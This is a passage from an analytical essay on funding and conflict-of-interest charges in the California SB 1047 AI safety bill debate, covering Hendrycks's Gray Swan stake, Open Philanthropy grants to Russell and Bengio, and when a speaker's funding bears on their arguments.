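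His evidence was a podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel. Calvin said that Wiener published an outline of a bill in mid-2023, then asked the Action Fund and the other co-sponsors to help him develop it. According to Calvin, they gave technical advice, but Wiener and his staff had the final say. This shows that the Action Fund had a large part in the bill, but not that it wrote the whole text. Astral Codex Ten attributes one part, a plan for a public computing cluster, to another co-sponsor, a progressive nonprofit outside the effective altruism movement.

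Calvin and Gorrell also differed over the order of events. In the podcast, Calvin had said that CAIS set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. After the article appeared, he told Pirate Wires that CAIS created the fund after Wiener had approached the group about co-sponsoring a bill. In the magazine's final version, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then invited the fund to co-sponsor. In all these accounts, Wiener approached CAIS first. But people worried about AI had already talked to him. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recalls that a former girlfriend once explained the risks to a state senator, who took them to heart, and he counts this as part of the bill's history.

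Gorrell put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at around $10 million, which was slightly too low, since four grants total about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022 and lists three more. One grant, for $1,433,000, mainly funded a fellowship for philosophers. Another provided $4,025,729 for general support in April 2023, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), a record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The last was for $1,866,559, in October 2023.

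The last grant complicates the charge of dependence. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) calls it an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. Wiener introduced SB 1047 four months later and Newsom vetoed it that September, so CAIS probably had Open Philanthropy's money throughout the campaign. But the funder had already announced that it was leaving, so Hendrycks had less reason to support the bill in the hope of a renewal. All four grants went to CAIS, a research charity, not to the Action Fund that lobbied for the bill.

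### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Gorrell focused mainly on Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded. It grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University and worked on its products in secret while he was promoting SB 1047. It launched publicly on 16 July 2024, two weeks after he testified for the bill before a legislative committee. Its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

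SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and hire outside auditors. Gray Swan sold products for making AI systems safer, and Gorrell argued that one of them, Shade, could collect the data an auditor would need. Hendrycks might therefore make money from a market he had helped create. He might also gain power over the whole industry if developers adopted his company's tests as the standard. Gorrell added that Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, which would give it an advantage if Britain passed a similar law.

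Hendrycks replied that the audits in the bill resembled those of an accounting firm such as PwC. An auditor would check whether a company had done what it said, and would not judge whether its tests were good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he, "as an advisor", had no part in such work. The final text of the bill supports his description of the audits, since it gave auditors the job of checking compliance.

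Gorrell noticed that this reply left a gap. Even if PwC did the audit, the developer would still need something to test its models with, and it could buy that from Gray Swan. Gorrell also objected that "advisor" understated the role of a co-founder. But his article had originally said that a new state agency could designate the auditors, and Pirate Wires had to correct this. The mistake mattered because an agency with that power could have sent business to a favoured company. Under the actual bill, Gray Swan would have had to compete for customers.

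On 25 July, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) said in a statement that it took no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business did not depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Hendrycks challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their own investments.

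A venture capital firm could hardly accept that challenge, because its business is holding stakes in companies. The challenge was fairer to individuals who had another job and another reason to be heard, such as professors with companies on the side.

Gray Swan did not say what the stake was worth. Astral Codex Ten first reported that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, and cited this as a reason for his reputation as "incorruptible". A footnote later clarified that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million referred to equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks says he turned down. The larger sum therefore relies on his own account, and he did not turn down that equity in response to Gorrell's article.

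Dan Hendrycks had advised xAI on safety since 2023. In TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he said that he held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest, terms he still had in April 2025. In November 2024, after the veto, he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models and was then valued at $14 billion. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that he had no equity there either, and joked that the job paid twelve times as much as xAI did, "namely $12 a year instead of $1".

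These arrangements support his claim that he was not working for money. They also make the Gray Swan stake harder to explain as an oversight. He had refused equity in xAI because it might compromise him, so he knew how a stake in a safety company would look while he campaigned for a safety law.

### What the divestment changed

Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan a month before the Assembly voted and two months before Newsom's veto. He therefore had no shares in the company that could rise in value if the bill became law during the last and most contested part of the campaign. His decision is also evidence that he didn't promote SB 1047 mainly to enrich himself, because he would then have had little reason to keep campaigning for it after giving up the shares.

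*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users and had raised another $40 million, so the shares may have been worth keeping. Because SB 1047 never took effect, this success supports the company's claim that its business did not depend on the bill. It does not quite refute Gorrell, who had argued only that the bill would bring the company more customers.

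The divestment could not change what had happened before 25 July. By then the Senate had passed the bill, and Hendrycks had explained it on social media, urged people to contact their legislators and testified for it while Gray Swan was preparing to launch. Anyone who relied on his judgment in those months would have wanted to know about the company. CAIS's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction is good evidence that the stake did not create his opinions. But helping to build a testing business may have made him think a testing requirement more useful, and neither he nor anyone else could easily rule that out.

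He also remained an unpaid adviser to the company and might still have wanted his co-founders to succeed. Gorrell's worry about power over industry standards didn't depend on share ownership, but it was the more speculative part of the article because nothing in the bill required developers to use Gray Swan's tests.

Later summaries of the dispute were imprecise. In November 2024 Goldman wrote that Hendrycks had been an investor in Gray Swan and that critics saw a conflict because the bill would make companies "use auditing tools". Hendrycks was a co-founder, which is a closer tie than an investor's, and the bill required an audit but no particular tool.

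### The professors' grants

Of the four professors who wrote the supporters' letter of August 2024 (Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell), Russell had the most substantial tie to a safety funder. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under his leadership. The centre probably would not have started in 2016 without Open Philanthropy, because Russell did not plan to announce it without substantial new money and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide that money soon.

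Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years from January 2021, so the grant was still running when Russell signed the letter. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a supplement of $200,000, which brings the three grants to Berkeley to about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 to another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its work with the centre.

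Open Philanthropy also spent $17,000 on a publicity firm to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which examines the dangers of advanced AI and proposes solutions. This payment was much smaller than the other grants but is in some ways more awkward, because it helped to spread Russell's own case to the public, while the others paid for research and students.

Bengio's tie was smaller. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila (Open Philanthropy 2017). Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal were to receive $1.6 million of it, and two professors at McGill University the rest. The grant would have run out about three years before the letter. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — AI Safety Research* records a further $2 million over two years for the institute, but it is unclear whether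 Mila was still spending that money in 2024.

Bengio became more closely tied to safety donors after the fight over SB 1047. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit lab that tries to build safe AI systems, with about $30 million in donations. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) lists Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as donors. Tallinn had also funded some of the groups on the list that Tan mocked. Donations made in 2025 cannot have paid for a letter written in 2024. A suspicious reader could say that Bengio was hoping for them, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

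Neither Politico nor Gorrell connected Hinton or Lessig with a safety funder. Hinton's known stake was in Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, so the investor he had most reason to please was Andreessen Horowitz, which was on the other side. Lessig made his name in internet law and copyright, not in the technical safety research that Russell's and Bengio's grants supported. The documented grants therefore involve two of the letter's four authors.

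Opponents of the bill could fairly complain about how the press treated Bengio and Russell. When TIME broke the news of the letter, it reported that Andreessen Horowitz had funded Li's company. It introduced Bengio by his Turing Award and Russell by his textbook, but did not mention that Open Philanthropy had funded research by both.

### Whether the opinions came before the money

The best defence of Russell and Bengio is that Open Philanthropy funded them because they already shared its views. In 2016 it wrote that Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, another safety group, and larger sums from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap" between its own view of AI safety and Bengio's. The views both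 men already held are enough to explain why they supported a safety bill seven or eight years later.

The defence is stronger for Russell than for Bengio. The 2017 grant record suggests that Open Philanthropy had some influence on what Bengio studied. He was free to choose his own safety projects, but the funder expected to discuss them with him every year and would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising. Over time, such a condition could lead a laboratory to study the questions its funder preferred. However, the condition applied to research and did not cover legislation. The funder also paid for Bengio's plans despite reservations from some of its technical advisers.

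Funding academics who already agree with the funder can still distort a public debate. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help. Even if it never changed a professor's mind, it could have given one group of professors more students, more conferences and more time to speak to legislators than colleagues who worried about other harms. Raji made a similar point when she told Politico that the network was far better organised than the groups concerned with civil rights. This version of the charge does not involve dishonesty, and showing that Russell held his views before 2016 does not rebut it.

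Supporters also replied that people on their side had given up money for their beliefs. That is true of Hendrycks, who gave up one stake and says he refused another. Hinton took a kind of risk by opposing a powerful fellow investor in World Labs. The defense is weaker for Russell and Bengio, because supporting the bill had no obvious financial cost for them and was unlikely to displease the funder.

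The professors' better defence is that their grants were public. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the exact sum of its first grant on its website and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's explanation. Staff at Berkeley and Mila reviewed the funder's pages before it published them. Hendrycks's critics, by contrast, could not have looked up Gray Swan before its launch.

Public records also make mistakes easy to catch. The New American, a conservative magazine, wrote in its account of Politico's investigation that CAIS had received "a $5.2 billion grant" from Open Philanthropy. Politico had written $5.2 million, which matches the funder's record of $5,160,000. The magazine's figure would have been more than a quarter of Moskovitz's fortune.

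## The view that arguments should be judged apart from who paid for them

Both sets of charges are open to the objection that an author's funding has no bearing on whether SB 1047 was a good bill. If Li's premises were true and her reasoning was sound, the bill would have harmed open-source development no matter who had invested in her company. If one of her premises was false, a critic could identify it, and a grant from Open Philanthropy to that critic would not weaken the criticism.

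### Why a funding charge looks like a fallacy

Many logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy to answer an argument by pointing to the interests of the person who makes it. They call this the circumstantial *ad hominem* (Latin for "to the person"). Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* gives the example of a politician defending his own bill before a municipal committee. He left the objections to the bill unanswered and said that the last speaker had "too good a reputation as a lawyer" to believe his own objections.

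Funding charges can also crowd out discussion of the bill. So many experts on frontier models have worked for AI companies or taken grants from safety funders that an opponent can make such a charge against almost any of them. An accused professor then has to use her reply to explain her finances. A legislator who accepted the charges against both sides would have disregarded Li's article and the supporters' letter without learning whether the shutdown rule covered a student's copy of a model. A charge may also continue to do damage after it has been answered well. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

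Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, made a related point using probability. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

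Yudkowsky thinks that expert opinion works in much the same way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts form their beliefs by looking at that evidence. A listener who knows only what the expert believes can infer that good evidence probably exists. Once she has examined the whole argument herself, the expert's belief adds almost nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

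The expert's funding should then add almost nothing either, since it affects what she says and not how well the evidence supports it. But Yudkowsky cautioned that the listener must be able to follow the technical argument, and that even then a good expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side. An early commenter on the post added that experts rarely present a complete technical case to an audience able to understand it.

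### How Bengio and Marcus answered Li

Two supporters of SB 1047 replied to Li in the way this view recommends. Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune on 15 August, nine days after her article, with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Gary Marcus wrote her an open letter. Neither mentioned World Labs or Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), although TIME had reported the investment in its story about Bengio's own letter. Neither explained the omission, so it may have been courtesy rather than principle. Marcus told Li he was sure she had argued in good faith.

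Li argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so making the original developer liable for misuse would force developers to "pull back and act defensively".

Marcus did not dispute that nobody can predict every use, but he replied that the bill did not require anyone to. It dealt with specific "critical harms", and even for those it required "reasonable safeguards" rather than complete protection. He added that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily, in discussions at the White House and in Seoul. If he was right, Li's premise about prediction was true but did not support her conclusion, because a developer could fail to foresee many uses without breaking the law.

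Li could have answered that a developer who released open weights would still have had to guess what strangers might do with them, and that a court would decide only afterwards whether the safeguards had been reasonable. A cautious company might therefore have held back a model. The argument would then have depended on how courts interpret "reasonable", a question a legislator could have put to a lawyer with no stake in AI.

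Bengio's answer on liability was weaker. He wrote that the complaint about punishing developers "does not hold up to scrutiny", but he supported this mostly by comparing AI with cars, electrical appliances and buildings. The comparison supports safety rules for AI, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 put liability in the right place.

Marcus also objected to Li's concern for "little tech", writing that a company able to spend $100 million on training a model was presumably worth billions and so was not very little. He did not mention the reported value of Li's own company, and his argument did not depend on it.

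Both men told Li that the shutdown rule applied only to models under the developer's control. Bengio said this exception existed so that open-source developers could comply. He conceded that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than today's, but he thought this was right. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against the developer's terms of use.

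That concession shifted the dispute from a misreading of the bill to a real disagreement over who should decide how much risk an open release may carry. Bengio wanted a democratic process to decide, rather than the most reckless company. Readers who disagreed with him could still learn from his argument what the dispute was about, which they could not learn from the Guardian's accusation that Li had "parroted" her investor.

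Bengio's article carried a note that Senator Wiener's office had facilitated it. If only arguments matter, readers could ignore this note too. They could do so when judging the article's claims about the shutdown rule, because they could look up the rule themselves.

### When a listener has to take someone's word

Other parts of Bengio's article were harder to check. He wrote that he and many other experts agreed that the bill was a bare minimum and that its requirements were light. A reader who has never tested a frontier model cannot tell how heavy the requirements are and has to rely on Bengio's word, which philosophers call testimony.

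*Fallacies of relevance*, part of an online critical thinking textbook, explains why a defence lawyer commits no fallacy by asking about a witness's past. The jury has to decide whether to trust the witness's testimony, whereas people can assess an argument without trusting the person who made it.

A single article usually contains both argument and testimony. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, notes that people who argue often ask their audience to accept some premises on their say-so. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt those premises if the speaker has a vested interest and the audience knows nothing else about them. He is sceptical that such an interest is ever a reason to doubt the step from the premises to the conclusion.

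Li said the bill required a kill switch in every model above the threshold. Anyone could check that by reading the bill, so a16z's investment was irrelevant to it. But her forecast that programmers would become "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate" relied on her knowledge of how programmers work, and a legislator could hardly test it before voting.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls a claim "esoteric" if a layperson cannot check it from her own knowledge. She has no opinion of her own on the subject to rely on, which is why she consults experts. Information about the experts' interests is often among the easier things for her to find, and Goldman considers it legitimate evidence even about sincere experts.

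Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, observes that laypeople mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. She lists conflicts of interest first among the things that cast doubt on an expert's honesty. Her example is taking money from someone who has a stake in people believing a claim, which could describe a grant from a safety funder as well as an investment by a16z. She also advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, but legislators had to vote on SB 1047 without one.

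Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday arguments, worked out when such doubts are fair. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) describes the appeal to an expert as reasonable but provisional. If an expert makes a claim within her subject, the claim is plausibly true, but the listener may ask critical questions, including whether she is biased. Some of these questions undermine the argument as soon as someone asks them, while others need supporting evidence. In the dispute over SB 1047, a documented investment or grant would be such evidence, but a rumour would not.

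Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, also limits what a critic can conclude. He discusses a parent who smokes and tells her child that smoking is unhealthy. If the child replies that her argument is worthless, he commits a fallacy, because she may have excellent evidence that smoking is unhealthy. If he only questions her sincerity, he may have a good point. Walton would ask whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic is concluding that the speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false.

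Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, goes further and says that people hardly ever commit the fallacy that textbooks describe. He says they allege bias to put listeners on their guard, not to prove a position wrong. He gives the example of a Canadian government scientist who told an audience in 2005 that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist first answered that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". He agreed only later, when Hitchcock suggested it, that he had meant that their arguments needed careful scrutiny. The example supports Hitchcock less well than he thinks, because it also shows how easily a warning about interests becomes a claim about motives.

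### How much a stake should count

An invented example can show how much less a listener should trust an expert with a stake. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, then hears that an independent expert opposes it. This expert opposes 80 percent of bad bills and 20 percent of good ones. Given 100 bills of each kind, he would oppose 100 in total, 80 of them bad, so his opposition should raise her estimate that this bill is bad from 50 percent to 80 percent.

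Now suppose that he owns shares in a company that the bill would regulate. Half the time the shares decide the matter and he opposes the bill whatever its merits, and the other half he judges as before. He would oppose 90 of the 100 bad bills, 50 because of the shares and 40 on the merits. He would also oppose 60 of the good ones, 50 because of the shares and 10 on the merits. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a bill he opposes is bad is

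(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

His opposition should therefore move the legislator only from 50 percent to 60 percent. If she doesn't know about the shares, she will move to 80 percent and be overconfident.

If the same expert supports a bill, the shares cannot be the reason. He would support 40 of the good bills and 10 of the bad ones, so 80 percent of the bills he supported would be good, the same percentage as for the independent expert. A statement against the speaker's interest is therefore as good evidence as an independent expert's statement, however strong the interest is.

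| How often the stake decides | Opposes a bad bill | Opposes a good bill | Chance the bill is bad if he opposes it | Chance the bill is good if he supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 80% |
| One time in ten | 0.82 | 0.28 | 75% | 80% |
| Half the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.98 | 0.92 | 52% | 80% |

A legislator might start out thinking a bill has a 50 percent chance of being good. Even if an opponent's financial stake always determined his position, his opposition would leave her estimate at 50 percent. Exposing his shares can therefore remove a reason to vote against the bill without giving her a reason to vote for it.

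Nobody knows the true numbers. The critics of Li and of Russell could not establish the most important one, which is how often a stake decides an expert's position. The example leaves out the expert's reasons, which the legislator may be able to check. It also assumes that he always speaks. If his shares only made him keep quiet about bills he liked, the legislator should give his opposition full weight and notice when he is silent.

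People also have several interests at once. Hinton's support for SB 1047 resembles a statement against interest, because he had invested in World Labs alongside a16z. But his stake may have mattered little to him, and a scientist who has warned publicly about AI has a reputation for consistency to protect. It can also be unclear which position an interest favors. Anthropic judged the bill good on balance even though the bill would have regulated it, but someone who thinks regulation shields large companies from competitors would not see that judgment as going against Anthropic's interest.

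### When a funder picks people who already agree

A legislator may also count the experts on each side. In the example, a second independent opponent would raise her estimate from 80 to 94 percent. Alvin Goldman shows that a second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes therefore adds nothing, and neither does someone who agrees with the guru 40 percent of the time whether the guru is right or wrong.

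A funder can mislead legislators about how many experts hold a view without changing any expert's mind. Suppose that 100 experts study a bill independently, and that 80 will oppose it if it is bad but only 20 if it is good. A funder who dislikes the bill chooses five of its opponents, pays for their research and introduces them to legislators. All five sincerely opposed the bill before they met him. But he could have found five opponents in either case, so a legislator who hears from them learns nothing about whether 80 experts oppose the bill or 20. She would learn more from a survey of all 100.

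A legislator who learns that Russell or Li held an opinion before the money arrived still does not know how many experts with other views never found a backer.

Officials can create the same problem for themselves by choosing experts who are committed to their reforms and therefore likely to endorse them. Walton describes a 2013 study by Haynes and colleagues, who interviewed Australian ministers, their advisers and civil servants about finding researchers to consult. The officials valued competence and integrity, which included independence, but they also looked for "commitment to the policy reform agenda".

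### When funding is relevant

A funding charge is relevant when readers have to rely on the author's word. When Pelosi referred her readers to Li, they had grounds to ask about a16z. Any legislator who gave the supporters' letter extra weight because experts had signed it had grounds to ask about Open Philanthropy's grants. But neither tie was relevant to whether the shutdown rule covered downloaded copies, and someone who answered that question by discussing investors or grants instead of quoting the bill was changing the subject.

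Legislators who cannot follow an argument can also judge it by how its author treats critics. Anderson suggests asking whether someone keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. A legislator's aide could have checked whether opponents who still raised the kill switch in late August addressed its limit to copies under the developer's control. The test works only if critics have published a refutation, as Marcus and Bengio did.

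Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased, which was roughly the legislators' position. The legislator in the invented example ends up at 50 percent whether the two disagreeing experts are independent or have equally strong stakes on opposite sides. Funding charges against both experts therefore help her choose between them only if one expert's tie is more likely to have affected his judgment than the other's. It therefore matters whether a foundation grant compromises a professor as much as company shares do.

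## Whether a grant compromises an academic as a company stake does

Fei-Fei Li ran a company in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested, and Stuart Russell ran a research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded. The case for treating Li's tie as worse is that shares can make their owner rich, while Russell's grants went to a university for research and students and came from a charity that published the amounts.

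Someone defending Li could answer that personal wealth is only one of the things that bias people's judgment, as the National Academies' committee recognised. Open Philanthropy largely funded the start of Russell's centre, and he might need its money again when the grant ran out. Comparing the two ties requires asking what each gives a person to hope for and to fear.

### Six kinds of tie

The table compares six kinds of tie in their typical form. Several people in the dispute had more than one.

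| Tie | Does the person gain from the bill's fate? | Can the payer withdraw the money? | Did the payer choose the person for existing views? | Can an outsider find the tie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Yes, if the bill changes the company's value | Rarely, but investors can refuse further funding | Usually not | Hard for a private company |
| Company job | Often, through shares or job security | Yes | Mostly for skill | Usually easy |
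| Consultancy | Indirectly, through future work | Yes, quickly | Sometimes | Often hard |
| Company grant | Indirectly, through the laboratory's funding | Usually at renewal | Sometimes, by choice of topic | Depends on the professor's CV |
| Philanthropic grant | Rarely in money, but the bill may advance a shared cause | Usually at renewal | Often | Easy if the funder publishes its grants |
| Salary from an advocacy group | Little in money, more in reputation | Yes | Nearly always | Easy |

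Company shares look worst when judged by personal gain. Grants are harder to classify because the money goes to an institution. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, an article on medical advice, describes a framework that separates benefits to an individual from benefits to the person's institution, and money from professional status and intellectual commitments. In those terms, Russell's grants gave Berkeley money and Russell professional standing. Neither benefit depended directly on whether SB 1047 became law.

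The grants look more compromising than a company stake in one respect, because a funder can decline to renew a grant, whereas a founder who annoys an investor usually keeps her shares. Russell's largest grant was due to end in January 2026, about 17 months after he signed the letter supporting the bill. He had tenure and a famous textbook, so he would have kept his job without the grant, but some of his students and staff might have lost theirs.

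Funders have used this power elsewhere. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty because law students there had helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A professor at the faculty might have learned from this to be careful, without receiving a threat.

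Advocacy groups hire people who already agree with them, and Open Philanthropy often looked for agreement too. Selecting people this way makes it less likely that the money changed anyone's mind, but it also makes the recipients' agreement weaker evidence of what other experts think. A company that hires a computer scientist to build databases has less reason to ask what she thinks about legislation, so her views may be more representative when she is hired and more open to influence afterwards.

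Philanthropic grants are more visible than company stakes. Open Philanthropy's web page *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) gives the recipient, purpose and month of a grant of only $37,000. A private company need not publish its list of shareholders, and World Labs did not confirm its investors until after Li's article. Company grants to professors fall in between. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors and, for 118 of them, could not tell whether they had ever received one.

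### Rewards for results and rewards for opinions

Shares and grants also give people different reasons to speak. Suppose a professor owns $5 million of shares in a startup, and a bill's defeat would raise their value by 2 percent, or $100,000. She would receive that gain if the bill failed even if she had said nothing about it. If writing an article made defeat one percentage point more likely, the article would be worth

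0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

to her on average. Now suppose a colleague runs a centre on a $10 million grant that has an 80 percent chance of renewal. If he publicly opposed a bill his funder liked, and this cut the chance to 75 percent, the centre would lose

0.05 × $10,000,000 = $500,000

on average. None of that money would have gone into his own bank account, but he would bear the loss as a director and might have to dismiss people. He would face it whether the bill passed or failed.

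The figures are invented, and the second result holds only if the funder punishes disagreement. If the funder doesn't care what the professors it funds say about bills, speaking costs the centre nothing. The example also treats bias as a calculation. The shareholder may want the bill to fail because she would be $100,000 richer, and this may bias how she reads the evidence even if she never works out what her article is worth.

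A founder can face both pressures, since she owns shares and may need more money from her investors. This is the best reason for thinking Li's tie is stronger than an ordinary shareholding. It also makes her position more like Russell's, since each might have had to ask an interested organisation for further funding.

### Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic

A charity differs less from an investor if it has its own interests in AI companies. Open Philanthropy had close links to two, and the older dates from its $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The charity expected this partnership to matter more than the money.

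The grant was for "general support", which is broader than the safety work an Open Philanthropy spokesperson later described to Politico. On the same page, under "Relationship disclosures", Open Philanthropy reported that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

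The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired Karnofsky, who had served on OpenAI's board until 2021. By February 2026 he was leading development of a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, had also been a non-voting board observer. He and Cari Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

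The couple transferred the stake after the veto, so they still held it while California was debating SB 1047. A critic could argue that the bill would have burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, which already presented itself as the careful company. Anthropic's shares might then have risen, leaving Moskovitz with more money to give to people like Russell.

The investment is documented, but the rest of this argument is inference. Nobody has shown that the bill would have made Anthropic more valuable, or that Russell considered the possibility. The argument also fits poorly with the companies' behaviour, because Open Philanthropy's grantees supported the bill before Anthropic did and against OpenAI's wishes.

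The argument is stronger when it is about shared beliefs instead of profits. People who live together, marry and move between the same organisations may come to agree about which dangers matter and which remedies are sensible. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, accused the funder of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In her view, the funder supports safety work that an AI company can accept and neglects people who want the company to stop.

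Open Philanthropy had turned down Elmore's request for money, so she has a grievance as well as relevant experience. It might have refused because it thought a pause was unwise or her group was ineffective. Her complaint would still matter for SB 1047, because the bill regulated frontier models without halting their development. A funder that preferred this middle course could have made it look more popular among safety researchers than it was, even if it never discussed the bill with them.

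Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, rejects the idea that it serves Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Moskovitz has said that he invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic should slow down.

Many safety researchers have also turned against the company. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including a former employee, protested outside its headquarters. This opposition is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole field works for Anthropic. But it came two years after the fight over SB 1047, so it doesn't show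 what any grantee felt free to say in 2024.

According to a public summary, Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff who investigate grants to list relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, they may have to tell other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The policy also bans staff from trading in certain companies. These rules reduce the risk that an employee will favour a friend or profit from a grant. The summary doesn't cover the donors' investments or what grantees say in public, which worry the critics most.

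The financial link could soon become more direct. The grants to Russell and Bengio came from a fortune that Moskovitz made at Facebook. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Smith expects Coefficient to be one of two main channels for donations by newly rich employees of AI companies.

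A professor whose grant was funded with Anthropic shares would be closer to the position of someone with a company grant. Donors who still held shares might dislike research that hurt the company, even if the company had no say. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives for this reason, and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, found no published policy from several other safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety, on donations from employees of leading AI companies.

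### How much company money reaches AI researchers

If funding seldom changes what academics conclude, it matters less which kind is worse. The best-known study of technology companies' money in AI research, by Abdalla and Abdalla, measures how common that money is but not its effect on opinions. They took the names of tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley from department websites, then searched the professors' web pages and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI.

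Of the 149 professors whose funding could be established, 77, or 52 percent, had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When jobs, internships, consultancies and company funding for a doctorate or postdoctoral post were also counted, 125 of 148 professors, or 84 percent, had some tie.

The figures were higher for professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received money directly from companies. On the wider count, 32 of the 33 (97 percent) had a tie.

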